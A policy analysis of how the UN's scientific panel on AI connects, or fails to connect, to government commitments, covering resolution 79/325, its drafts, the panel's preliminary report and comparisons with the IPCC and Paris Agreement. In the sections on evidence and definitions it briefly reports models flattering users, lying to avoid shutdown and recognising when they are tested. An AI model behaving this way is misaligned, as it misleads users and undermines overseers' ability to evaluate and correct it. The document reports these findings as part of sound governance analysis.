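# Linking the UN scientific panel on AI to government commitments

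## The UN Panel on AI and what a link to commitments would require

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, or UN Panel, is a group of 40 experts who assess research on artificial intelligence (AI) for UN member states. The UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, created it in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. It is a science-policy body, which means it assesses research for governments but does not make policy. The best-known body of this kind is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The resolution that created the UN Panel also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting where the experts present their report.

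No government has to answer that report or act on it. In some other fields, governments have agreed rules or developed practices under which a scientific finding obliges someone to respond, decide, report or change a limit. Below, "link" means such a rule or practice. Whether anyone could build a link for AI depends first on what governments have already set up and what they considered but dropped.

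### From a proposal to a resolution

In September 2024, an advisory body convened by Secretary-General António Guterres published "Governing AI for Humanity", which proposed an international scientific panel on AI. Minkara, writing for the UN Information Center in Washington, traces the UN Panel directly to that recommendation. Days later, on 22 September, the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation in which governments decided to establish a panel and start a dialogue. They left the terms of both to later talks.

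Costa Rica and Spain led those talks in New York from January 2025. The calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists six texts that they issued between 28 February and 17 July: an elements paper, a "zero draft" and four revisions. Costa Rica's ambassador, Chan Valverde (2025), and a Spanish colleague put the last revision under a silence procedure, meaning that it would go forward unless a delegation objected by 1 p.m. the next day. The wording changed again before the General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August.

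### What resolution 79/325 provides

The UN General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325. It has twelve operative paragraphs, the numbered ones in which the Assembly decides or requests something.

The UN Panel's forty members serve in their personal capacity for three years. They issue one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and thematic briefs when they see a need. Non-prescriptive means that the experts set out evidence and options without telling governments which option to choose. They synthesise and analyse only existing research. The Assembly gave them no power to test an AI system, commission an experiment or demand data from a company. The preamble to the Assembly's resolution limits both the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue to the non-military domain.

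The experts' work reaches governments in two ways. The experts present the annual report at the Global Dialogue, and up to twice a year their two co-chairs update the General Assembly and hear delegates' views. This split is awkward because the Global Dialogue receives the report but has no power to decide anything. Under paragraph 4, it is a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing best practices. The resolution gives the General Assembly only updates on the experts' work and does not tie them to any decision, although the Assembly can adopt resolutions and could take up a finding whenever enough states wished.

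Paragraphs 2 and 3 govern appointments. The Secretary-General recommends a list of candidates after an open call. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. Paragraphs 4 to 7 set up the Global Dialogue, which meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Companies, academics and campaign groups attend alongside governments. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary.

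Paragraph 8 comes closest to a political result. The co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI internationally. These understandings are an input to the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, where the Assembly may also decide whether the UN Panel continues.

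Paragraph 9 is the only place where the Assembly asks anyone to take the UN Panel's contributions into consideration. It only "encourages" UN agencies to do so, and the subject is capacity-building, which means helping countries that lack computing power, skills and institutions for AI. Under paragraphs 10 and 11, the Secretary-General provides a secretariat "within existing resources", and states, companies and foundations may add support through voluntary contributions if these are made public.

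Most of the text's legal effect is clear from its verbs. "Requires" occurs only in paragraph 2, where it applies to candidates for the UN Panel. Only paragraph 11 calls on states directly, for money and help with travel.

### What earlier drafts contained

Some earlier texts gave the experts more tasks. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which compiled delegations' suggestions, also included horizon scanning and early warnings about fast-moving technologies. Neither task was kept as a separate duty. The next text already had the experts writing an annual synthesis of research trends, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* by CADE, a civil society project that followed the talks.

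| Text, 2025 | Where the UN Panel would report | What governments would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | Global Dialogue | "Non-binding outputs" |
| Zero draft, 19 March | Global Dialogue | Nothing beyond a co-chairs' summary |
| Revision 1, 15 May | A new "Plenary on AI" under the General Assembly, twice a year | A declaration on AI governance for the Assembly to adopt |
| Revision 2, 4 June | Global Dialogue; General Assembly once a year | A chapter on AI governance in the 2027 review |
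| Revision 3, 24 June | Global Dialogue; General Assembly up to twice a year | A separate resolution on AI governance before the review |
| Revision 4, 17 July | As in revision 3 | A negotiated declaration, as an input to the review |
| Adopted text, 26 August | As in revision 3 | "Common understandings", as an input to the review |

The first revision of the draft resolution had the strongest link to government commitments. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes a Plenary on AI, a subsidiary of the General Assembly that would have met twice a year to discuss the experts' work and give them input. In years when the Global Dialogue met in New York, its co-chairs would have consulted governments in advance on a declaration for the Assembly to adopt. Three weeks later, the second revision removed the Plenary and added the word "non-prescriptive", as CADE's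 *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* records. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* also replaced the declaration with only a "substantive chapter" on AI in the coming review. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), published that month by the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital, raised serious concerns about whether the two new bodies would live up to their promise.

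The drafts did not weaken steadily from there. The third revision restored a second yearly exchange with the Assembly and, as Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports, added a plan for a separate resolution on AI governance. The fourth turned that resolution into a declaration. Paragraph 8 of the draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, still referred to "intergovernmental negotiations" on a text that companies and other groups could also endorse. The adopted resolution replaced "negotiations" with "consultations" and dropped the declaration. Dropping it probably matters more than it appears to, because others can quote a declaration back to those who endorsed it. Common understandings could turn out to be equivalent to a declaration, or they could be a few paragraphs that nobody has to endorse.

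None of these texts contained a duty to respond, which is an obligation to answer a finding publicly within a set time, whether or not the answer is to act. Between May and August, governments gave up a standing body devoted only to AI and a regular occasion for agreeing a text. Either could have grown into a link between the panel and government commitments, though neither would have been one when adopted.

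### The UN Panel's first months

The Secretary-General proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Members serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. In its first publication, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists members from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs.

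The panel's members had less than five months to write something for Geneva. Bengio and Ressa described the process to the General Assembly on 19 June, in the first of the exchanges the resolution provides for. According to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary* (2026), the members split into seven working groups, each open to all members. They met in person once, in Madrid in April, and otherwise met online two or three times a week. They decided early on to issue a preliminary assessment because there wasn't time for a full one. Ressa warned delegates that 40 people who must agree will move towards the centre, and that they should read the result as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The first full annual report is due in 2027.

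The meeting also showed that, in practice, an exchange with the Assembly involves questions and comments but no decisions. Delegates could speak for three minutes, or five on behalf of a group, before the microphone cut out. Bengio used part of the time to ask for money for more in-person meetings of the panel, which has to work "within existing resources" and whose members have other jobs.

### The preliminary report

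The UN Panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. It covers seven domains: the science of AI and where it is heading; uses in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security and the environment; human rights, information and democracy; culture, personal autonomy and child safety; and management, governance and reliability. The report omits military uses because of the resolution, and the experts read this restriction as covering chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military domain.

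The experts count over 40 types of governance instrument, from statutes to company codes of ethics, and find them fragmented, concentrated at the corporate level and rarely designed to measure real-world effects. Some include no measurement, and others record only inputs such as money spent or training held. The experts see a risk that governance will become symbolic. Leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they define those thresholds themselves and nobody outside verifies them. Most governments, including many rich ones, lack the technical staff to assess the most capable models. The experts add that policymakers may have to decide before the evidence is clear, which complicates any link to commitments that depends on proof.

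The remedies the experts discuss are general. They write that a balanced approach would combine binding law with softer tools such as technical standards and voluntary commitments by developers. They also say that developers, governments and scientists need a more continuous forum than the current series of summits, and call a UN platform "one promising option". They come close to prescribing when they write that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, represent a change that "demands action", and that liability and incident-reporting rules need to account for who controls such a system. But they do not say which government should do what, or by when, and their mandate leaves them little room to do so.

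They also list the effectiveness of governance instruments among the subjects on which evidence is still limited, and propose it as a topic for a thematic brief, alongside child safety, the environment and AI in financial markets. Such briefs could be important because the field moves so fast. But the resolution doesn't schedule any discussion of briefs published between two Global Dialogues, beyond whatever the co-chairs choose to mention in an update to the Assembly.

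At the launch, Guterres told governments not to wait. UN News' *‘The science is here’* quotes him as adding, "What we do with it is now up to all of us," which accurately describes the legal position.

### One finding on its way through Geneva

The UN Panel found that companies largely design the evaluations of their own frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Some disclosures are compulsory, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. AI has no equivalent of the standardised assessment by independent third parties that medicines and aircraft undergo, so the Panel concludes that "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill". The report gives an example from the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model and other advanced systems proved able to find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The developers themselves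 decided to restrict access to a chosen group of organisations, which was arguably responsible.

Governments had this text for five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports over 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* allots one hour to presenting the experts' report, followed by two hours of government statements.

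People heard at least the substance of the finding. Guterres called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. Rebecca Finlay, who co-chaired the session on safe and trustworthy AI, reminded delegates of that call the following day, according to the UN Transcripts. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* notes that the talks in Geneva, like the experts' report, acknowledged a widening gap between what AI can do and the methods for managing its risks.

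The organisers had announced that the thematic sessions would identify possible priority actions "for consideration in the Co-Chairs' summary", according to the UN Transcripts. The co-chairs of the Global Dialogue, Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, then observed four areas of "emerging convergence". *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), reproduces them. First, AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity. Second, divides in computing power, data and skills persist and require investment. Third, human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention throughout the life of an AI system. Fourth, no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, which makes the UN a useful place to convene.

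The four areas do not include independent testing, verification or the developers' control over evidence. They also omit the red lines that civil society groups had asked for, including bans on biometric mass surveillance and social scoring, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. It would be unfair to blame the two ambassadors, whose task was to record where 163 delegations seemed to be converging. A demand that falls on a handful of companies in two or three countries was unlikely to qualify. Including independent testing would not have obliged any state to act, because a co-chairs' summary records what the co-chairs heard, and governments do not vote on it or sign it.

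The last duty in the sequence is therefore for two diplomats to write a summary. After that, nobody is required to use the finding. Under paragraph 8, the next co-chairs are to take into account the summaries of previous Global Dialogues and contributions from other stakeholders when they draw up the common understandings of 2027, but the UN Panel's reports are not listed. The co-chairs may still use the reports, and in November 2026 the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urged them to do so, proposing the experts' work as a "trusted scientific compass" for the consultations.

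The UN Panel has promised to respond to governments, rather than governments to the Panel. The Panel writes that it will take the outcomes of the Global Dialogue into account and "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States".

### Binding and accountable commitments

The usual proposal for linking the panel to government commitments is a treaty or a law, but this conflates two properties of a promise that are better considered separately.

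A binding commitment is an obligation under international or domestic law. An accountable commitment is a promise, binding or not, whose maker must report on it, be reviewed by others and face some consequence for failing to keep it. A treaty that obliged its parties to "promote independent testing of advanced AI" but provided for no reports and no reviewer would be binding but not accountable, because nobody could tell whether the parties had complied. An AI company's voluntary promise to admit outside testers before each release would be accountable, though not legally binding, if the company published a yearly account of the testers' access, let an auditor check that account, and stood to lose a public contract for any breach the auditor found.

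The difference between binding and accountable commitments matters at the UN because General Assembly resolutions generally do not bind states outside the organisation's own budget and internal affairs. Binding commitments would have to come from treaties, regional law or national legislation. Bodies that cannot legislate can still seek accountable commitments, since states can agree to report and undergo review without first agreeing on a law. Only the record in other fields can show whether such commitments change behaviour.

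### Six steps from a finding to a consequence

Six steps separate a sentence in a scientific report from a change in someone's conduct. The finding on developer goodwill is again the example, though everything from the third step on is hypothetical.

1. **Finding.** A science-policy body reaches a conclusion definite enough for someone to act on. The one about goodwill qualifies: it identifies a condition (assurance rests on what developers choose to do) and a cause (no standard independent assessment).
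2. **Receiving body.** An institution takes delivery of the finding and has power to act on it. For AI, the Global Dialogue takes delivery and the General Assembly has such power as there is. A duty to respond would belong here. It might oblige governments to publish, within six months, what they intend to do about independent testing, even if the answer were "nothing" with reasons.
3. **Commitment.** A government or company undertakes to do something specific. The few states that are home to frontier developers might promise to require outside testing before release, or the developers might promise to submit to it.
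4. **Reporting.** Whoever made the promise gives an account of it at fixed intervals and in a form that allows comparison: which models went to testers, who the testers were, and how much access they had.
5. **Review.** Somebody else checks the account. It could be an auditor, a regulator or a group of other governments. The UN Panel itself would be an uneasy choice, since passing judgment on a particular state's record sits badly with a non-prescriptive mandate.
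6. **Consequence.** Failure costs something. The cost may be a fine or the loss of market access, or no more than a published verdict that competitors and voters can use.

For AI, the UN has the first of these steps and two unconnected halves of the second. The other four are missing, but governments may not have to build them all in one place. A UN finding could in principle trigger a procedure under a regional law, with reporting and review also handled under that law.

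Some of the steps can also start automatically if governments agree on a trigger, a condition that sets off a fixed procedure or obligation once someone finds that it has been met. The receiving body then no longer chooses whether to begin. The political argument happens earlier, when states decide what the condition is and who determines whether it has been met.

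## Who controls the findings: governments, companies and independent scientists

Whoever has the final say over a finding also helps decide how much an obligation tied to it would require. In climate science, governments and authors share the final say. Governments have no such power over the UN Panel's reports. A single scientist has the final say over the International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment that came out of a British summit in 2023.

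### How governments and scientists produce a climate report

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has 195 member governments, which meet in a plenary. Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the plenary decides the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval, and a smaller bureau administers them. Governments first use their power over a report at the scoping stage, when experts draft an outline and the plenary approves it. Before anyone writes a chapter, governments have therefore settled which questions the authors must answer.

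Governments have less control over who the authors are. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and the bureau chooses among them for expertise and for a balance of regions, genders, institutions and disciplines, according to Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. The authors join one of three working groups, which cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions. They meet repeatedly and argue until they agree, without voting. Where they can't agree, they describe the competing interpretations and grade the uncertainty in a fixed vocabulary, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent.

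Drafts then go out for several rounds of comment. Outside experts read the first draft, and governments join them for the second. The authors have to consider every comment but don't have to accept it.

Line-by-line approval comes last and applies only to the Summary for Policymakers, a few dozen pages at the front of a report that can run past 2,000. Delegates and authors go through the summary together, sentence by sentence, often for a week or more. A sentence is approved once no delegation objects to it, which gives each government something close to a veto over the summary. The authors also have a check on the governments, because the summary must stay consistent with the chapters, which governments can accept as a whole but cannot edit.

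In return for this work, governments get a text they can use in their dealings with one another. A delegation that has agreed to a sentence will find it awkward to call that sentence disputed science at the next round of climate negotiations. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a UN University policy brief (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025), credits the procedure with securing political buy-in from all 195 governments while keeping the assessment independent.

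The main drawbacks of government approval are delay and less pointed findings. An IPCC assessment cycle takes five to seven years. Velasco and colleagues list political negotiation over scientific summaries among the drawbacks, and note that governments may shape what the authors emphasise or soften. Oweke adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. In Berlin in 2014, delegates approving the summary on cutting emissions removed figures that grouped countries by income. The material remained available to specialists in the underlying report, but most ministers would not look there.

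### Two AI assessments without a plenary

The UN Panel has no plenary and no approval session. The United Nations' *FAQ* describes the Panel's findings as "not subject to UN review or approval", and the experts write in their preliminary report that they had full discretion over its content.

Governments have some influence over who the experts are. They vote on the final list and can nominate candidates, and the Secretary-General must give their nominations "due consideration". The draft of May 2025 would have given states more say. According to CADE, it proposed a 20-person appointment committee, with ten members nominated by states and elected by the proposed Plenary on AI, and ten chosen by the Secretary-General. Governments dropped that committee. Two UN agencies and ODET, the UN's digital technology office, reviewed the candidates instead, the Inquirer reports. The United States objected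 to "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members.

Once the experts are appointed, governments can comment on their work but cannot change it. Governments also decide at the 2027 review whether the UN Panel continues. This influence is crude, but it gives experts who want their mandate renewed a reason to keep large blocs of states content.

The lack of a plenary also left the UN Panel without rules of procedure. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on operating principles and adopted a vague resolution out of expediency. The two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must therefore write the rules as well as apply them. The preliminary report rests on "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point in it. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues object that this smooths over disagreements the experts have a mandate to document (*UN Scientific Panel on AI's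 Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, 2026). They also could not tell how the experts had chosen their topics. They suspect that the prominence of frontier AI and catastrophic risk reflects the research agendas of some well-known members, whose integrity they don't doubt. If governments had approved an outline, readers would have known who chose the topics, though the outline would not have been more scientific.

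Governments wanted the UN Panel to be independent of the UN as well. Oweke describes UN agencies competing for mandates and donors' money, sometimes by giving governments self-serving advice. Member states were unwilling to leave the secretariat to ODET and wrote a wider group of agencies into the resolution. ODET still coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other agencies. The United Nations says the secretariat supports the experts' scientific work and does not direct it, but Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the secretariat and the experts because ODET has its own policy mandate.

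The International AI Safety Report has a much simpler chain of command. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the procedure for the first edition, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, now co-chair of the UN Panel. The chair appointed the writers and had final authority over scope, content and wording. An advisory panel of experts nominated by the countries at the Bletchley summit, plus one from the UN, was to meet at least twice to comment on drafts. If its members could not agree, the chair decided, and anyone who still objected could have a differing view noted in a footnote or appendix. The report was not allowed to make policy recommendations.

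The International AI Safety Report came together quickly. The British government published the rules for it in February 2024, and the full report, with contributions from 96 experts, came out in January 2025. But governments did not have to agree to the text, so they remained free to dispute it later.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report, first edition | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | Governments, in plenary | The chair | The experts, within the General Assembly's mandate |
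| Who chooses the authors | The bureau, from nominations | The chair | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who settles the wording | Governments and authors for the summary, authors for the chapters | The chair | The experts |
| What happens to dissent | Delegates bargain until nobody objects; authors describe scientific disagreement | A footnote or an appendix | No fixed procedure; members need not endorse every point |

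### Whether governments must help to shape what they commit to

During the negotiations in New York, the bloc of 134 developing countries asked for a light channel through which governments could guide the UN Panel's administration and governance. It also wanted governments to be more involved in nominating experts. Northern countries "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence", according to Oweke, who had represented the bloc in AI negotiations at the UN before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

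The argument for involving governments starts from Oweke's claim that they treat an institution as legitimate if it responds to their priorities, represents different national circumstances and pays attention to the politics around a decision. Experts who work in complete isolation risk producing findings that policymakers consider irrelevant. The strongest version of the argument, which Oweke does not make, is that governments commit only to findings they helped to shape. Oweke thinks the UN Panel could still earn legitimacy through open procedures, visible independence and reports that represent diverse perspectives.

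Supporters of the strong version can cite the IPCC, whose reports informed the main climate agreements, but the climate record cannot show how much government participation in drafting the science contributed to those agreements. Governments had a treaty in mind from the start. Bommasani recounts that the IPCC's founding mandate included identifying elements for "a possible future international convention on climate". States that already want an agreement are more likely both to help draft the science and to sign what follows.

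Governments that take part in a scientific assessment may still reject its findings. More than 400 experts worked on the International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development between 2005 and 2008, and their reports favoured agroecology and criticised industrial farming. Governments helped to oversee the work and met to approve its summaries, but the United States, Canada and Australia were among the countries that rejected the final assessment. Velasco and colleagues attribute the rejection to divergent economic interests and entrenched policy positions.

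A further problem for AI is that a plenary that reassured some governments would repel others. The US delegate who spoke about the appointments said that Washington would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. In a plenary working by consensus, those regimes would have a say over every sentence. The developing countries asked for much less, and their request might have been compatible with independent authorship. But it would be hard to design any channel for government influence that would be welcome to both the bloc and the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

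### Whether obligations would bend the science

The opposing argument is that political power corrupts an assessment. Velasco and colleagues argue that separating assessment from regulation "consistently enhances credibility by insulating expert work from political pressures". Their model is the UN's radiation committee, which evaluates evidence and leaves other bodies to set standards. The claim is plausible, but they do not measure credibility or compare bodies that only assess with bodies that also regulate. Velasco heads AI policy at ODET, and the brief praises the choice of an independent panel for AI.

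This argument covers two fears. The Northern negotiators feared that governments would tamper with the text. The brief is mainly concerned about experts holding regulatory power, and it treats line-by-line approval as a workable trade-off. A link between the UN Panel and government commitments could avoid both problems if the experts wrote their report alone and a separate body received it and decided what followed.

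Even then, attaching an obligation to the text would make its wording matter more. Suppose that governments agreed to require outside testing of frontier models whenever the UN Panel found that developers control the safety evidence. That finding has no such consequence today, but under the new rule it could delay a product by months, so a company or its home government would have good reason to want it reworded. They could influence the wording without a vote on it, by nominating sympathetic experts, arguing for a narrower scope, withholding data or pressing reviewers to add "in some cases". Keeping assessment and regulation in separate institutions would not prevent any of this.

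The experts might also adjust their own conclusions. A cautious member could soften a finding to avoid triggering a burdensome procedure, and an alarmed one could strengthen it to trigger the procedure. The UN University brief does not settle how often scientists would give in to such incentives. Governments fight over the IPCC's summaries even though it has no regulatory power, which suggests that political pressure depends more on what is at stake than on a body's formal powers.

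So the risk probably grows with the size of the obligation. A duty to respond would add little risk, since a government free to answer "no, for these reasons" has only a small stake in the exact wording. If a finding automatically stopped a company from releasing a model, the people writing the finding would need far stronger protection.

### A compromise from Oxford

In April 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative paper *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed giving governments limited power over the text. It separated the scientists from the politicians more clearly than the draft that governments were then negotiating, in which both of the panel's committees consisted of individuals.

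An expert committee of 15 to 20 people would write the annual report. People with current direct ties to a government or to industry, or with significant indirect ties such as large consulting fees, could not join, but former employees could. Four working groups, each with 15 to 20 additional specialists, would supply material on capabilities and risks, impacts, accessibility, and sustainable development. Up to three members of each group could have industry ties. Companies and civil society would each have an advisory council that could comment on drafts and, if its members were unanimous, add a footnote to the report.

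Governments would sit on an advisory council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly for three years. The council would approve the list of experts and the final report. The experts' wording would stand unless a two-thirds majority voted to change it, which would take 27 votes if all 40 members took part. Any state on the council could attach a footnote of dissent, so a single government could record its objection without holding up the text. The working groups' reports would appear in preliminary form before the council considered the annual report, so anyone could see what the council had changed.

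The two-thirds rule deals well with obstruction by a single state, but it creates two other problems. First, 27 of the council's 40 governments could overrule the scientists. IPCC authors can resist a sentence that contradicts their chapters, but the experts in the Oxford proposal could not veto an amendment. Second, if the council failed to reach consensus, the report as a whole would also need two-thirds approval, so 14 states could block it. Morse and colleagues do not explain what would happen then. A council of 40 is also quicker than a plenary of 193, but most governments would have no part in the text, which weakens the buy-in that the council is meant to create.

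Governments adopted neither the council nor the ban on experts with industry ties. Footnotes might still be useful, because the UN Panel can write its own procedures and could invite governments to publish their objections next to its findings without letting them change the wording.

### Company employees on the UN Panel

Negotiators largely agreed that big technology companies should not steer the UN Panel, but the General Assembly then appointed several of their employees. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya; Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind; Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta; and Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Salesforce. Oweke also counts four members out of forty whose main jobs are at big American technology firms, some of which have faced accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by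 their own staff.

Other members have founded or run smaller AI businesses. Some also have ties to governments. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics, and Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Members serve in a personal capacity, but this does not remove an employer's interest in the result.

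There is a decent case for having company scientists on the panel. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the private sector produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, so experts without any industry experience might miss a good deal. The four company scientists also did not prevent the finding that safety assurance depends largely on developers' goodwill, which was probably unwelcome to their employers. However, outsiders cannot tell whether the experts softened or dropped other findings. Tucker and colleagues ask the UN Panel to publish meeting summaries, records of its deliberations and its responses to outside comments, which would help outsiders judge this.

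The main safeguard is the continuing duty the UN General Assembly placed on panel members to disclose conflicts of interest. This improved on the zero draft, which tied disclosure to the nomination. The International Chamber of Commerce, or ICC (2025), a business group, welcomed the principle of disclosure in its reply to that draft. But the Assembly did not specify who must examine the declarations, whether anyone must publish them, or when a member should withdraw from a discussion.

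When the preliminary report came out in July 2026, Tucker and colleagues found no declarations of individual members' interests. By contrast, the European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of its experts' declarations, and the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential but has a standing committee to review them. The strictest approach is to exclude anyone with a conflict, as the European Union (2025) intends for its own scientific panel on AI, whose experts should be independent of every provider of AI systems. Tucker and colleagues recommend published, itemised declarations, a standing committee, and rules on when members must step aside. One of these critics, Dignum, supported creating the UN Panel and served on the advisory body that proposed it.

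### Donors

The UN Panel's funding raises similar questions. Its named donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money originally came from technology. Tucker and colleagues point out that the report gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate cash from in-kind support, but they stress that this is not evidence of capture. They propose pooling the contributions so that nobody could trace a particular output to a particular donor.

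*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, September 2026), an investigation for the British news outlet Byline Times, reported close ties between the UN Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A conflict of interest is a reason to examine a finding more closely, but it does not prove that anyone distorted the finding. Outsiders would need to see the members' declarations and the terms of each donation to examine the panel's findings properly.

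### Evidence that only companies hold

Companies could influence the findings even if none of their employees sat on the UN Panel, because they hold much of the evidence and the experts cannot demand it. The preliminary report describes a promising method of training a classifier on a model's internal activations to predict, for example, whether the model is being honest. For a closed model, outsiders can use this method only if the developer grants them deeper access. Developers also hold the records of how people use their systems after release, and no common standard exists for analysing them without compromising privacy.

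Tucker and colleagues accuse the UN Panel of warning against developers' self-assessment while basing its own claims about AI capabilities on evidence from developers or people close to them. This is partly fair. The Panel took the scores in its main chart from Epoch AI, a research group that is not a developer, but OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, one of the three tests in the chart. The Panel also acknowledges that models may have memorised answers to public tests, and that some may recognise when they are being tested. It doesn't explain how it corrected for any of this.

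The problem would become more serious if findings had consequences. If a finding could oblige a developer to accept outside testing but depended on data only the developer held, the developer could postpone the obligation by withholding the data. Governments would first have to require disclosure or agree that missing data would count against the developer.

### A definition of AI without developers

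Even a well-supported finding is of limited use if it does not identify anyone who could be asked to act. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the UN Panel's definition of AI draws attention away from the people responsible, and compares it with three earlier definitions. In 2019 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU's AI Act of 2024 restored the reference to design. The UN Panel's experts write that AI systems "perceive, learn and act", and mention neither objectives nor anyone who sets them.

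Salvaggio sees the same habit in the findings. The experts write that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Salvaggio replies that companies strengthened this tendency by training on human feedback, and that executives chose to release the result. In Salvaggio's view, models that lie to avoid being shut down also do so because of how developers prompted them.

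Some of this criticism is overdone. The experts introduce their definition with the words "broadly speaking" and do not present it as a legal text. Elsewhere they write that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and Salvaggio quotes with approval their statement that "the primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions". Models can also behave in ways their developers did not expect, but a company can be responsible for behaviour it did not intend, as a carmaker is for faulty brakes.

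The wording of a finding affects how easily governments can link it to commitments. If the experts write that developers release models which deceive their testers, rather than only that AI models deceive their testers, they also identify who could be required to report, test or wait. They could word their 2027 report this way without recommending any policy, and so stay within their non-prescriptive mandate.

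## Scheduled reviews: how climate reports feed national pledges

Even a precisely worded finding changes no commitment unless someone is required to consider it. To address this, climate negotiators set a schedule in the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty that nearly every country has joined. Every five years, governments review their collective progress in light of the latest research, and each then submits a new national pledge.

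### From an IPCC report to a national pledge

The IPCC's reports go first to a committee of government delegates, the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice (SBSTA). SBSTA belongs to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty behind the annual climate conferences, and also serves the Paris Agreement. Its delegates question IPCC authors and draft text on the findings by consensus. The conference is the receiving body because only it can turn that text into a decision.

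The reports also inform the global stocktake, a review held every five years under Article 14 of the Paris Agreement. The stocktake begins with collecting information, which experts and delegates then discuss in a technical dialogue. The dialogue's co-facilitators write a synthesis, and governments negotiate a political outcome at the conference. Governments assess only their collective progress, not the progress of individual countries.

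Each government's pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, comes next. The UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* uses the word "shall" for its obligations, most of which are procedural.

| Step | What the treaty requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Global stocktake, Article 14 | The conference must hold one every five years, using the best available science | What governments conclude from it |
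| National pledge, Article 4 | Each party must submit one every five years, "informed by" the stocktake, and pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving it | The size of the cut, and whether the party achieves it |
| Reporting and review, Article 13 | Each party must report its emissions and its progress, and undergo review by technical experts | What the party does about the reviewers' suggestions |
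| Compliance, Article 15 | A committee of experts must help parties carry out the agreement and promote compliance | Any penalty: the committee must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive" |

Some important phrases are weaker than they sound. A new pledge "will" go further than the last one and reflect a country's "highest possible ambition". Developed countries "should" set targets for absolute cuts across their whole economies. The conference cannot raise a pledge it finds too low, whereas the parties to the ozone treaty can tighten binding limits for every party.

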